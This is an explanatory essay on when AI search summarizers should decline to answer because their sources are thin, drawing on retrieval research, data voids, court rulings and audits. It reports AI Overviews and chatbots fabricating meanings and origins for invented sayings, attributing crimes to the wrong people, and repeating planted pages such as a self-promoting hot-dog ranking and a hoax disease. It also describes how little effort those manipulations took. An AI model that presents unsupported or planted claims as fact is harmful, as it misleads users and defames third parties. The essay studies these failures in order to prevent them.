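# When AI summarizers should refuse for lack of sources

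## What makes a source base too thin to summarize?

An automated summarizer is an AI system that retrieves or receives several sources and writes one text from them. A familiar example is Google's AI Overviews, the short texts above the links on many search pages. Google reported in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that they had more than a billion users. Chatbots that search the web, news assistants, and tools that summarize scientific papers work in much the same way.

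A summary's source base is the set of documents it should rest on. It may be too thin because there are few pages, because the pages copy one another, or because they don't cover the point the user asked about. The summarizer can then refuse to give a summary or an answer, which researchers often call abstention. A system that refuses too seldom gives readers unsupported claims, which the cited sources don't back, while one that refuses too often withholds answers that its sources did contain.

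In a hypothetical case, a user asks why a small town's council dismissed its treasurer, and the summarizer retrieves four pages. One is the council's notice that the treasurer's post is vacant, two are from websites that reprint the same anonymous accusation of theft, and the fourth is a news story about another town's treasurer. None of them gives the council's reason, and the notice does not even confirm a dismissal, since the treasurer may have resigned.

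### From query to summary

Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reproduces the company's own account of how these texts come about. Other summarizers follow roughly the same steps:

1. The user enters a query.
2. The language model may add related searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. For a user who wants to fix a lawn full of weeds, Google gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as examples.
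3. The search system looks for matches in its index and ranks them, using signals such as topic and freshness.
4. It selects the top results and passes extracts from them to the model.
5. The model writes a text from those extracts.
6. The system adds links to pages that support the text.

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. At the fifth step the model also has its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored during training, so it can write fluently even where the extracts are inadequate. Nothing in the sequence makes the system stop when the evidence is poor, so a designer has to add that check.

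The need for one is clearest at the third and fourth steps, because of the way many systems search. In semantic retrieval (also called "vector" or "dense" retrieval), an embedding model turns each passage in the index, and the query, into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the *k* passages whose lists are closest to the query's, with *k* set by the developer. Unlike a keyword search, which returns nothing if no document contains the term, a nearest-neighbour search always returns something, because some passages are always the nearest. Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* warns developers that they will get *k* results (50 by default) "even if the nearest neighbors aren't that similar", including for nonsensical or off-topic queries.

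This explains the fourth page in the treasurer case. A story about another town's treasurer is close in meaning to the question, so the search returns it if the index has nothing better.

Each result carries a similarity score, so a developer could discard everything below some minimum. Microsoft offers such a threshold as a preview feature, but advises against using it when a system combines vector search with keyword search, because the merged scores are too compressed and volatile. The scores can also be close together. In the documentation's sample output, shown with a query about Azure services that support full-text search, the search product scores 0.800 and a media product in third place scores 0.787. And a high score means only that a passage resembles the question, so a passage about the other town's treasurer might score very well.

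*Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested several retrieval systems on 51 questions about a document, including five that the document could not answer. The system with dense retrieval answered four of those five and wrongly refused 11 questions that the document could answer. A system that searched for plain text strings made neither kind of error. Five questions are far too few to rank retrieval methods by, but the dense system's errors in both directions suggest that it had trouble telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just answering too readily.

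### Relevance and sufficiency

The decision to summarize ought to depend on whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, meaning that together they contain what an answer requires. Retrieval systems instead rank passages by relevance, and a passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. A system can therefore retrieve many relevant passages and still lack the information needed to answer the question.

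*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the second notion precisely. The context is the set of facts in the retrieved passages. It is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given that information. A plausible answer here means one of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. It becomes sufficient with the added sentence that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. The first sentence was relevant but not sufficient, and the second doesn't mention a country either, so a system has to judge sufficiency from the whole set of passages rather than grade them one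 at a time. The definition also rules out conclusions that don't follow from the context. If a passage gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, a system can't conclude that Bob was born there. Inconclusive or contradictory context also counts as insufficient.

A live system can use this definition because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, though the system may not apply it well. But a sufficient context may contain a wrong answer. Suppose the treasurer's anonymous accuser had written that the council dismissed her for stealing. The four pages would then contain a plausible answer to the user's question, so the context would be sufficient, even though the answer rested on one unnamed person's word. If the accuser alleges only theft, concluding that the theft led to the dismissal is the same sort of leap as the one about Bob's birthplace. A sound summary therefore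 needs sources that are credible as well as sufficient in this sense.

Relevant but insufficient material is common even in researchers' test collections. Musique is a standard set of questions that require combining several facts, and each question comes with 20 text snippets. Joren and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample and found the snippets insufficient in 55.4% of cases.

The missing fact may still be in the index. In *MAM-AI* (2026), the developers of a medical tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar pooled the top 20 results of seven retrieval methods. The pool held a relevant passage for 96.5% of the queries in their Kenya test set by a lenient standard, and for 89.4% by a strict one. Yet two queries about the same patient and condition, one using the words "severe nausea" and the other "hyperemesis gravidarum", drew very different answers. For one query, the search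 found the text on how to manage the condition. For the other, it found the same source's definition section and a study exercise, and the answer was vague. Both sets of passages were on topic, but the second was thin because the search missed the management text, which was in the library.

### Data voids

In other cases the gap is real. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018, and *Data Voids*, a report he wrote that month with the researcher danah boyd, popularized it. The report applies the term to searches for which the available relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018). According to boyd's later account in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, Golebiewski chose the label after the two noticed people seeding the web with material around new terms, apparently to draw curious people further in.

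A search engine can only rank what exists, so when there is little good material on a subject, poor material reaches the first page. Golebiewski and boyd searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results, but the first page consisted mostly of automatically generated entries from weather and directory sites, which produce a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone ever ran the search. Golebiewski and boyd argue that somebody with an agenda could get onto that first page fairly easily with one new website and a little search engine optimization. Similarly, little is written about a small-town treasurer, and few people search for one until a dismissal gives them a reason to.

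The 2019 revision of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* lists five types, based on how people exploit them: breaking news, new terms that manipulators invent and then promote, outdated terms that people still search for but writers no longer use, related concepts that manipulators split into separate clusters, and disturbing queries that have long returned bad results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses a division closer to a summarizer's problem, because it is based on the state of the results, which may be of low quality, of low relevance, or changing rapidly.

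Thinness describes the pages a summarizer has, whereas a data void describes the topic. A void normally produces a thin source base, but a poor search can also produce a thin source base where no void exists, as happened with the midwives' tool.

### The ways a source base can be thin

Putting these accounts together gives six conditions, each with an example:

- There is no source at all. A search for a random string of letters finds no page, because no page contains it.
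- There are very few sources. Harrold-Oklaunion has a handful of real pages among the generated ones.
- There are many copies of one origin. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites based in Moscow that republish claims from Russian state media and similar outlets.
- All the sources are unreliable. When Robertson and colleagues searched for "vril lizards droning process", they got a set of websites supporting a conspiracy theory about parasitic lizards.
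- The pages are on the topic but lack the fact. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, give the case of a user who asks for a city's average income when the passages contain two people's salaries.
- The event is too recent for anyone to have checked the reports. In the first hours after the shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, manipulators pushed a false link to the "Antifa" movement onto the front page of search results.

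These conditions can overlap, as they do in the treasurer case. Of its four pages, one concerns the wrong town and two are the same text, so the only evidence on the question of *why* is a single anonymous accusation. Copies are the hardest of these problems for the system to notice, because two sites that carry the same claim look like corroboration unless the system traces both to their origin. Only independent sources, whose reports do not derive from one another or from a common origin, add real support. Sadeghi argues that blocking known Pravda sites does little good, because the network keeps adding domains and the same claims circulate elsewhere. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers data for filtering such claims, so the company has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. But copies add no independent support, however large or small the problem is.

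Defects other than thinness can also make an answer unreliable. Muhamed and colleagues sort such defects into six categories: missing information, ambiguity, contradiction, a false premise in the question, a mismatch in the level of detail (as with the city's average income), and a request for an opinion when the passages contain only facts. More pages could fix missing information or a mismatch of detail, but they can't settle a matter of opinion, such as which of two paintings is more beautiful.

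### What the summarizer can do

With the four pages, the system has five options. The first is to write a full summary, which in practice means presenting theft as the reason for the dismissal. The four pages don't support that claim, and they still wouldn't if it later turned out to be true.

In a partial summary, the summarizer reports what the sources support and tells the reader what they leave out. Here it might report that the council lists the post as vacant and that none of the pages it found gives a reason. Deciding whether to mention the accusation is harder, because a mention would spread it but an omission would hide something the user will find with one click.

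The system can also search again, for council minutes or a local newspaper. This makes sense when the first search was at fault, as it was with the midwives' tool, but in a true data void it mostly uses up time. Joren and colleagues note that a model may also ask for more information. If two towns share a name, asking the user which one they mean may help more than ten further searches.

Showing links without a summary is an older practice. Google said in March 2025 that AI Mode, its more conversational search feature, generally falls back on web results when confidence in the quality of the AI response is not high, and it expected this to happen more often with current events. Before AI Overviews, Google already placed warning banners above results it judged poor or badly matched. Robertson and colleagues stopped seeing the low-quality banner in August 2024, although the quality of the results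 had hardly changed. A system that shows only links asserts nothing itself, but in the treasurer case two of the four links lead straight to the accusation, which readers would then see without any comment.

The last option is to refuse, which a chatbot can do in words and a search engine can do by omitting the summary. Google says it has made changes designed to limit AI Overviews on "uncommon or nonsensical searches" where good information is scarce.

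### Refusals on policy grounds

AI systems also decline requests when an answer might be harmful or would break a content rule. The same Google document separately provides for keeping AI Overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. A user who sees no overview cannot tell whether the sources were too thin or the topic was restricted.

Researchers differ on whether to separate refusing for lack of evidence from refusing harmful requests. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats both within one framework, which considers abstention from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish selective refusal, which responds to defects in the information supplied, from compliance refusal. There is some evidence that the two are also separate inside a model. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) compared two directions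 in which training would push the internal weights of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. One direction came from a single example that teaches abstention, and the other from lessons in refusing harmful requests. The cosine between them was −0.03, which means they were nearly at right angles. After the abstention training, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and none of the harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive. This is one small model, and larger ones may differ, but the results suggest that a developer can teach a summarizer to hold back for lack of evidence without making it more likely to refuse in general.

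The two kinds of refusal also end differently. If the council published minutes that gave its reason, the summarizer would no longer lack evidence and should answer. But a rule against repeating anonymous accusations of crime would still cover the two reprints.

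## What has gone wrong when summarizers filled a gap?

In mid-May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within about two weeks people were sharing screenshots of strange answers, including one that recommended eating at least one small rock a day and one that suggested using glue to keep cheese from sliding off pizza. Of these two, only the rock answer came from a lack of sources.

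### Rocks and glue

At the end of that month, Google explained that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that few pages addressed the question seriously. It called this a data void. One of the only pages on the subject was a satirical article from The Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its own site, and the overview drew on that copy and linked to it. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the answer attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley. The republication probably made the joke harder to detect, because most readers know The Onion as a humour site, whereas a page on a software company's site looks like ordinary technical material.

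Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and says this is why they generally don't make things up. The rock answer met that rule because a web page backed it up. Hardly anyone wanted the answer, so refusing would have done very little harm. Google could have shown only the links, or said in the overview that the only page on the subject was a joke.

The pizza answer is different because the web has plenty of serious advice on making pizza. Google blamed the answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", though it otherwise regards forums as a good source of first-hand information. The system needed to choose its sources better, and a refusal would have withheld an answer that the web could supply.

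The company said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. These included better detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, limits on satire, limits on user-generated content in answers that could mislead, and restrictions on overviews for queries where they weren't proving helpful. It also pointed out that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It reported that overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in seven million unique queries. But that figure counts harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, and an overview can be wrong without breaking a policy, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

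### Invented sayings

In April 2025 people noticed that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an AI Overview that explained it as an established saying. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which, according to the overview, meant that you can't trick the same person twice. Wired magazine reported on the fad and also found an overview that gave "never throw a poodle at a pig" a biblical origin.

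No source existed in these cases because the users had just invented the phrases. A nearest-neighbour search would still return something, such as pages on badgers or real proverbs, and the model can then work out a meaning from its parametric knowledge. The interpretation of the badger phrase is a reasonable guess, but the claim that people actually say it is unsupported. For the poodle proverb, the system went further and made up a biblical origin.

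A good answer would have been that no page records the saying. The summarizer could still have offered an interpretation, as long as it labelled it as a guess, and many users would have been happy with that.

Google told Wired that for nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and that an overview sometimes appears to give helpful context. Google had announced better detection of nonsensical queries 11 months earlier. The phrases may have got through partly because asking what an idiom means is a sensible request. An invented idiom can't be distinguished from an obscure real one by its wording, so a filter that looks only at the query will struggle. A system has to check whether the phrase appears in the search results.

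### One page about hot dogs

Unlike the badger users, Germain planted false information on the web. He did so in February 2026, after a search optimization expert told him that a single blog post could change the answers AI tools gave other people. He posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked him first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part, and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. It took him about 20 minutes, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

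Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews were presenting his ranking as fact. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reportedly did not, but the report gives no reason. Claude might have treated the page as a joke, required a second source, or not retrieved the page.

The topic was a data void until Germain filled it, so the only source was his own unreliable page. An honest summary would have been short: the only ranking found is on the personal website of the man it ranks first, and no other page mentions the contest. Germain notes that in ordinary search, someone who clicks through to a website whose owner calls himself the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist can see the bias immediately. A summary without that attribution hides it.

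He repeated the trick with a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview with Scientific American, the host typed the phrase into Google and got an overview praising Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly directs traffic while spinning three hoops.

A later attempt by someone else failed, and the failure is informative. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own page, which put her first at a subsequent hot dog contest in Paris, but the AI tool that she tested went on naming Germain. He thinks the main reason is that his claim had by then appeared in more places, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim in order to expose it as false. If he is right, the system treated a debunking as support. (A minimum number of sources would not have helped against that, and planted pages can defeat such a rule in other ways too.)

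Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. His hot dog example was harmless, but he also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online, and financial advice that came from sponsored content. He mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. A company that writes such a post is doing much the same thing as Germain did, but for commercial reasons.

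### A disease with four documents

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing the eyes. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the four documents the team posted about it: two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review.

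The team made the hoax easy to spot. At least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". In the acknowledgments, the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and it listed the Lord of the Rings among the funders.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, treated it as real. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The second group is more worrying because a patient who has never heard of bixonimania can't be suspicious of the name.

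Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how information travels from the web through a model's training and into its answers, but it isn't clear that training was the route here. The chatbots began describing the disease within weeks, which is quick for a training run, and Copilot searches the web, so at least some of the answers probably came from retrieved passages. That could also explain why the systems missed such obvious jokes, since a retrieved extract on symptoms might not include the acknowledgments or the sentence admitting the hoax.

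The right response depended on the question. If a user asked about bixonimania by name, a chatbot could have reported that it found only two unreviewed papers from one group and that one of them describes itself as invented. If a user asked about sore, itchy eyes, the chatbot should have answered rather than refused, because doctors have written plenty about those symptoms. It should have relied on that literature and left bixonimania out.

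Nature reported the full story in April 2026. ChatGPT is the only chatbot that the reports show changing its answer, and it later changed back. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT told the journal bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", then described the disease as real when asked again a few days later. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. The reversal suggests that the first, correct answer was partly luck, perhaps depending on which passages the search returned or how the question was worded.

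Researchers made the same mistake when they cited the preprints in peer-reviewed work, presumably without reading them. One journal retracted its article after Nature contacted it, and the retraction notice mentioned three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server has taken down both papers, but for two years a summarizer that gave extra weight to peer-reviewed articles could have found one that seemed to confirm the disease.

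### People and companies confused with others

In the cases so far, the summarizer described something that somebody had invented. In the next cases, the facts may be true of someone, but the system attributed them to the wrong person or firm.

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Nova Scotia. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after seeing an AI Overview about him, and later apologized publicly, according to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*. In a suit filed in Ontario the following February, he said the overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports MacIsaac's claim that the system had confused him with another man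 with the same surname. That is plausible, but no court tested it. Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that MacIsaac had sought $1.5 million and that a notice ending the suit reached the court on July 29, 2026.

MacIsaac is well known, and there are many pages about him. If his account is right, the only gap was about sexual offences, because the pages about him recorded none and the pages that did record them were about someone else. A careful system would have summarized his career and written nothing about crimes. Google replied at the time that overviews change often and that it uses such errors to improve the system, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle News, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google over AI summary*.

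An American case on similar facts is still going. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison became the television series "Black Bird". He alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole "according to Wikipedia", and later as serving it for the murders of three women. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not say this. A system could easily have confused the two men, since any page about one is likely to discuss the other. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October Keene added more statements to the suit, including one from June 2026 that placed him in a North Carolina prison. None of this has been proven, but if he describes the citation accurately,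 readers saw Wikipedia cited for a claim that its article did not contain.

### What the German courts decided

A Munich court has examined source support in detail. On January 20, 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Six days later, a second overview claimed that the publisher billed people for "business listings" and "premium gold packages" after telephone calls that had never taken place. The publisher and a subsidiary applied for an injunction, and on May 28 the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of it.

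The overview's first listed source was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company, and a sworn statement from the publishers' side denied any connection. The story of the telephone calls evidently also came from the law firm's article, so the overview had attributed one company's conduct to another.

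Google argued that it merely displays other people's information, as a search engine does, and is therefore liable only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because it considered the overview to be the company's own statement. It reasoned that the overview presented the results in its own words and structure, with a summary, a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. "Above all", the court said, the overview contained claims that did not appear in the search results.

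The court also considered what Google could reasonably have done. Under German case law, search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, because they have no contact with the pages' authors and the internet would be unusable without search engines. But the court reasoned that a company can check its own summary without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. Google had not done this even after the publishers complained. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they then used. According to the publishers, a similar overview was still appearing on February 10.

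The court also rejected the argument that readers can follow the links and check the answer themselves. An overview is a complete answer with no visible sign of unreliability, so readers have little reason to check it, and the feature would be much less useful if they had to.

Some of the allegations did have a kind of source. Google submitted reviews in which customers complained of poor service and paid subscriptions that never arrived. The court accepted that claims such as the publisher ignoring letters might come from individual reviews, but it prohibited those claims too. Under German law, anyone who makes a statement that seriously damages a business's reputation must show that it is true, and a few posts by unknown users were not enough. The publishers lost on two smaller points because they had not shown that an alleged collaboration with a debt collector was untrue, and because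 another statement did not appear in either overview.

By the time of the ruling, Google's system was producing different overviews for the same search. These warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. A good partial summary in January would have contained something close to this warning. Google said that machine learning had revised the text and that there was no longer any danger of repetition. The court thought the old claims might return, and Google had given no binding undertaking. After the ruling, Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The court had found no information on the linked pages about the alleged connection between the two businesses.

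Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin decided for Google in a case about AI texts that named a perfume brand alongside cheaper imitations. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the Berlin judges stressed that the texts reflected the actual search results and that a link backed each statement. But the Berlin case was about whether Google had used a trademark, not whether it had damaged someone's reputation, so the two rulings don't establish that German courts protect supported summaries and punish unsupported ones. SKW Schwarz also reads the decisions as drawing only a soft line, and thinks a provider might be liable even for a summary with no invented claims if the text reworks its sources enough to look like an independent statement.

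Other German courts have moved toward the Munich court's position. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for overviews in principle, and a May 2026 decision from Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, so the law may still change.

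### Which failures a sufficiency check would have caught

A check for sufficiency as Joren and colleagues define it, run before the model writes, should have stopped the explanations of invented sayings, because no retrieved page could have contained the phrase, let alone its meaning or origin. It should also have stopped the claims about telephone calls in Munich and, if MacIsaac's and Keene's accounts are right, the criminal records attributed to them. In these cases the answer required a passage about one person or company, and the system had only passages about another.

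If a model confuses two men called MacIsaac when it writes a summary, a similar model may well confuse them when it grades the source passages. The comparison that the Munich court had in mind offers a second chance to catch the error, after the summary is written. A person or program takes the sentence about premium gold packages, opens the linked article and looks for the publisher's name.

Neither check would have helped with the rocks or the glue. The satirical article gives a daily amount of rock to eat, and the forum post gives a way to make cheese stick, so both answers match their pages. The same was true of Germain's page on the day he published it. To reject these answers, a system has to assess whether the source is credible, for example by checking whether a ranking's author put himself at the top.

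Bixonimania falls in between. The preprints supply symptoms and a cause, so extracts from them would pass as sufficient. But Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient, and a paper that describes a disease and also says that it is made up contradicts itself. A system that read a whole preprint would have had grounds to refuse, even if it knew nothing about preprints or their authors. After Germain's BBC article appeared, the sources on the hot dog ranking were contradictory in the same way, but the tool Notopoulos tested still named Germain champion.

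## How often do search engines and chatbots hold back?

Google has published rules for when an AI Overview should appear, and several groups have counted how often search engines and chatbots answer or hold back in practice. Screenshots of bad answers can't show this rate, since people rarely post a search that produced no summary.

### Google's stated rules

In its March 2025 document, Google says an AI Overview should appear only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". A missing overview can therefore mean that the evidence was poor, or that the ordinary results were enough, as when someone types a bank's name to find its website. Google says it has an even higher bar for showing information from reliable sources on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, such as those about health or finance.

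The document doesn't define high confidence, so nobody outside Google can check whether a particular overview met the standard. It also says overviews "may not appear" when a story is breaking and that Google has made changes "designed to limit" them for data voids, but this wording is loose enough to allow an overview about a shooting that happened an hour ago.

Google (2025) kept both conditions in a May edition of the document. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, gives only the first, that overviews appear when they are "additive to classic Search", and adds that they "often don't trigger". A later Google guide explains how the system retrieves pages but gives no conditions for omitting an overview.

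Google expected AI Mode to hold back less than AI Overviews from the start, and to answer more questions as its abilities and the company's confidence grew. An improving system should answer more questions under a fixed standard, but lowering the standard would also produce more answers, and users couldn't tell which had happened.

In November 2026 Google added a page for site owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. In the passages that Schwartz reproduces, the system first makes sure that the ranked results are relevant to the query. The law firm's warning in the Munich case might have passed that test. Google also applies checks before it shows a response, and it says the page explains how it checks that responses and links are accurate. Such a check could catch errors that pass the relevance test if it compares each claim with the linked pages.

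Google's AI overview sometimes appears despite the rule on nonsensical searches. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported in October that Google often shows one when its search can't match any page. For one made-up string of letters, the overview contained a note that the message might be a typo or "random keyboard input" and a question about what the user needed. In another example, Google tried to respond to the typo itself. Schwartz thinks the behaviour is not new and gives no figure for how often it happens.

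The first of those replies is a sensible response to a string of random letters, because it makes no claim about the world and asks what the user meant. But a researcher who records only whether the overview box appears will count it as a summary, which makes it harder to measure how often the system holds back.

### How often AI Overviews appear

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery recorded the results of 55,393 searches. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their program at Washington University in St. Louis collected trending searches from Google's American trends page, entered each one in a fresh browser with no search history, and saved any overview and most of the pages it cited. Overviews appeared for 7,583 searches, or 13.7%.

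The wording of the query made a large difference:

| Query | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| All queries | 13.7% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Questions starting with "how" | 84.3% |
| Questions starting with "why" | 73.4% |
| Questions starting with "who" | 47.9% |
| Questions starting with "did" | 39.8% |
| Everything except questions | 9.5% |

Longer queries were also more likely to produce an overview. Among queries that weren't questions, overviews appeared for 9.9% of those with one word and 38.7% of those with six or more.

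The 13.7% therefore depends heavily on what people searched for. Only about 8% of the trending searches were questions, and just over half were about sports, where overviews appeared 9.8% of the time. Without sports, the figure would have been 17.8%. If half of the searches had been questions, it would have been about 37%. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) cites a similar figure of 13.14% from Semrush, a company that sells search data, but the match may be a coincidence if Semrush used a different mix of queries.

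Overviews were rarer than average in politics (7.5%) and in law and government (9.6%), which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. They were about twice as common as average in health (26.6%), although health is sensitive too. The rate was 39.9% in science and 46.1% in hobbies and leisure.

None of these figures measures refusals for lack of evidence. Google sometimes displays a message that an overview is not available, and the program recorded those cases together with searches where neither an overview nor a message appeared. It could not determine the reason in either case. For example, many people who search for a team's name probably want the score, so an overview would add little even if the sources were good.

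We also can't tell from the figures whether Google holds back on breaking news. The rate was broadly stable over the 40 days, with short spikes around major public events. But the three busiest days coincided with the Oscars, the college basketball tournament and the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. These events were scheduled and had plenty of earlier coverage, unlike a shooting in its first hours.

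### How many claims the cited pages support

Xu and colleagues also checked the overviews that did appear. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, in one of three ways:

- For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the point. One overview said that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available on AXS, but its sources named only other sellers.
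- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. An overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its source said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another, for example about whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024.

This test measures whether the linked pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, but a reader who follows the links can't confirm it. The advice to eat rocks was wrong, but it would have passed because it matched its page.

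The 11.0% could be too high for two reasons. First, the program did not collect pages from social and video platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, even when an overview cited them. About 60% of the claims that were missing from the sources or contradicted by them came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported every one of these claims, which is a very generous assumption, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Second, weather pages change constantly, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it could look wrong by the time the program saved the page. Largely because of this, more than half of the claims on climate topics failed the check.

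The figure could also be too low. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the pages backed it only in vaguer terms. In one of their examples, an overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Some readers would call that unsupported. Counting all the vague cases, 4.4% of claims, as unsupported would raise the total to 15.4%. The model's labels seem fairly reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

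In 58.1% of the overviews, the cited pages left at least one claim unsupported. Google would have had to withhold all of those overviews to remove every unsupported claim by refusal alone. But in the median overview, the pages supported 93% of the claims, and deleting a sentence would often have been enough. Refusal makes more sense for the 205 overviews (2.7%) in which the pages supported fewer than half the claims, including 64 in which they supported none.

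Poor sources don't explain most of these errors. The median overview cited eight pages, and the cited domains scored 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.645 for the first page of ordinary results. (About 30% of the cited domains did not appear on that first page, although Google says overviews are based on top web results.) Credibility was almost unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims, with a correlation of about 0.045. A system that checked only source quality before writing would have missed most of these errors.

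If Google's confidence threshold works, overviews should be rarer on subjects where their claims have weaker support. Xu and colleagues found only a weak tendency like this across the 19 subjects, and it could easily be due to chance. But they couldn't examine the overviews that Google withheld, which might have been much worse than the ones it showed. They recommend that Google publish clearer rules on when overviews appear, along with performance targets for each subject.

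### False news claims

NewsGuard, Sadeghi's employer, tests chatbots instead. In its August 2025 audit, it put ten false news claims to ten leading chatbots. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. It then sorted the responses into those that debunked the claim, those that repeated it, and those that did neither, which it calls non-responses. The share of non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025.

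NewsGuard's "fail rate" adds the non-responses to the repeated claims. The first three rows of this table are its figures, and the last two follow from them:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not respond | 31% | 0% |
| Fail rate | 49% | 35% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

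The chatbots' fail rate fell, but they repeated false claims almost twice as often. Part of that increase came from answering more often, which also produced more debunkings. With non-responses excluded (last row), the share of answers that repeated a false claim still rose from 26% to 35%, so the answers were less reliable on average. However, NewsGuard uses current claims in each audit, so the 2025 claims may also have been harder.

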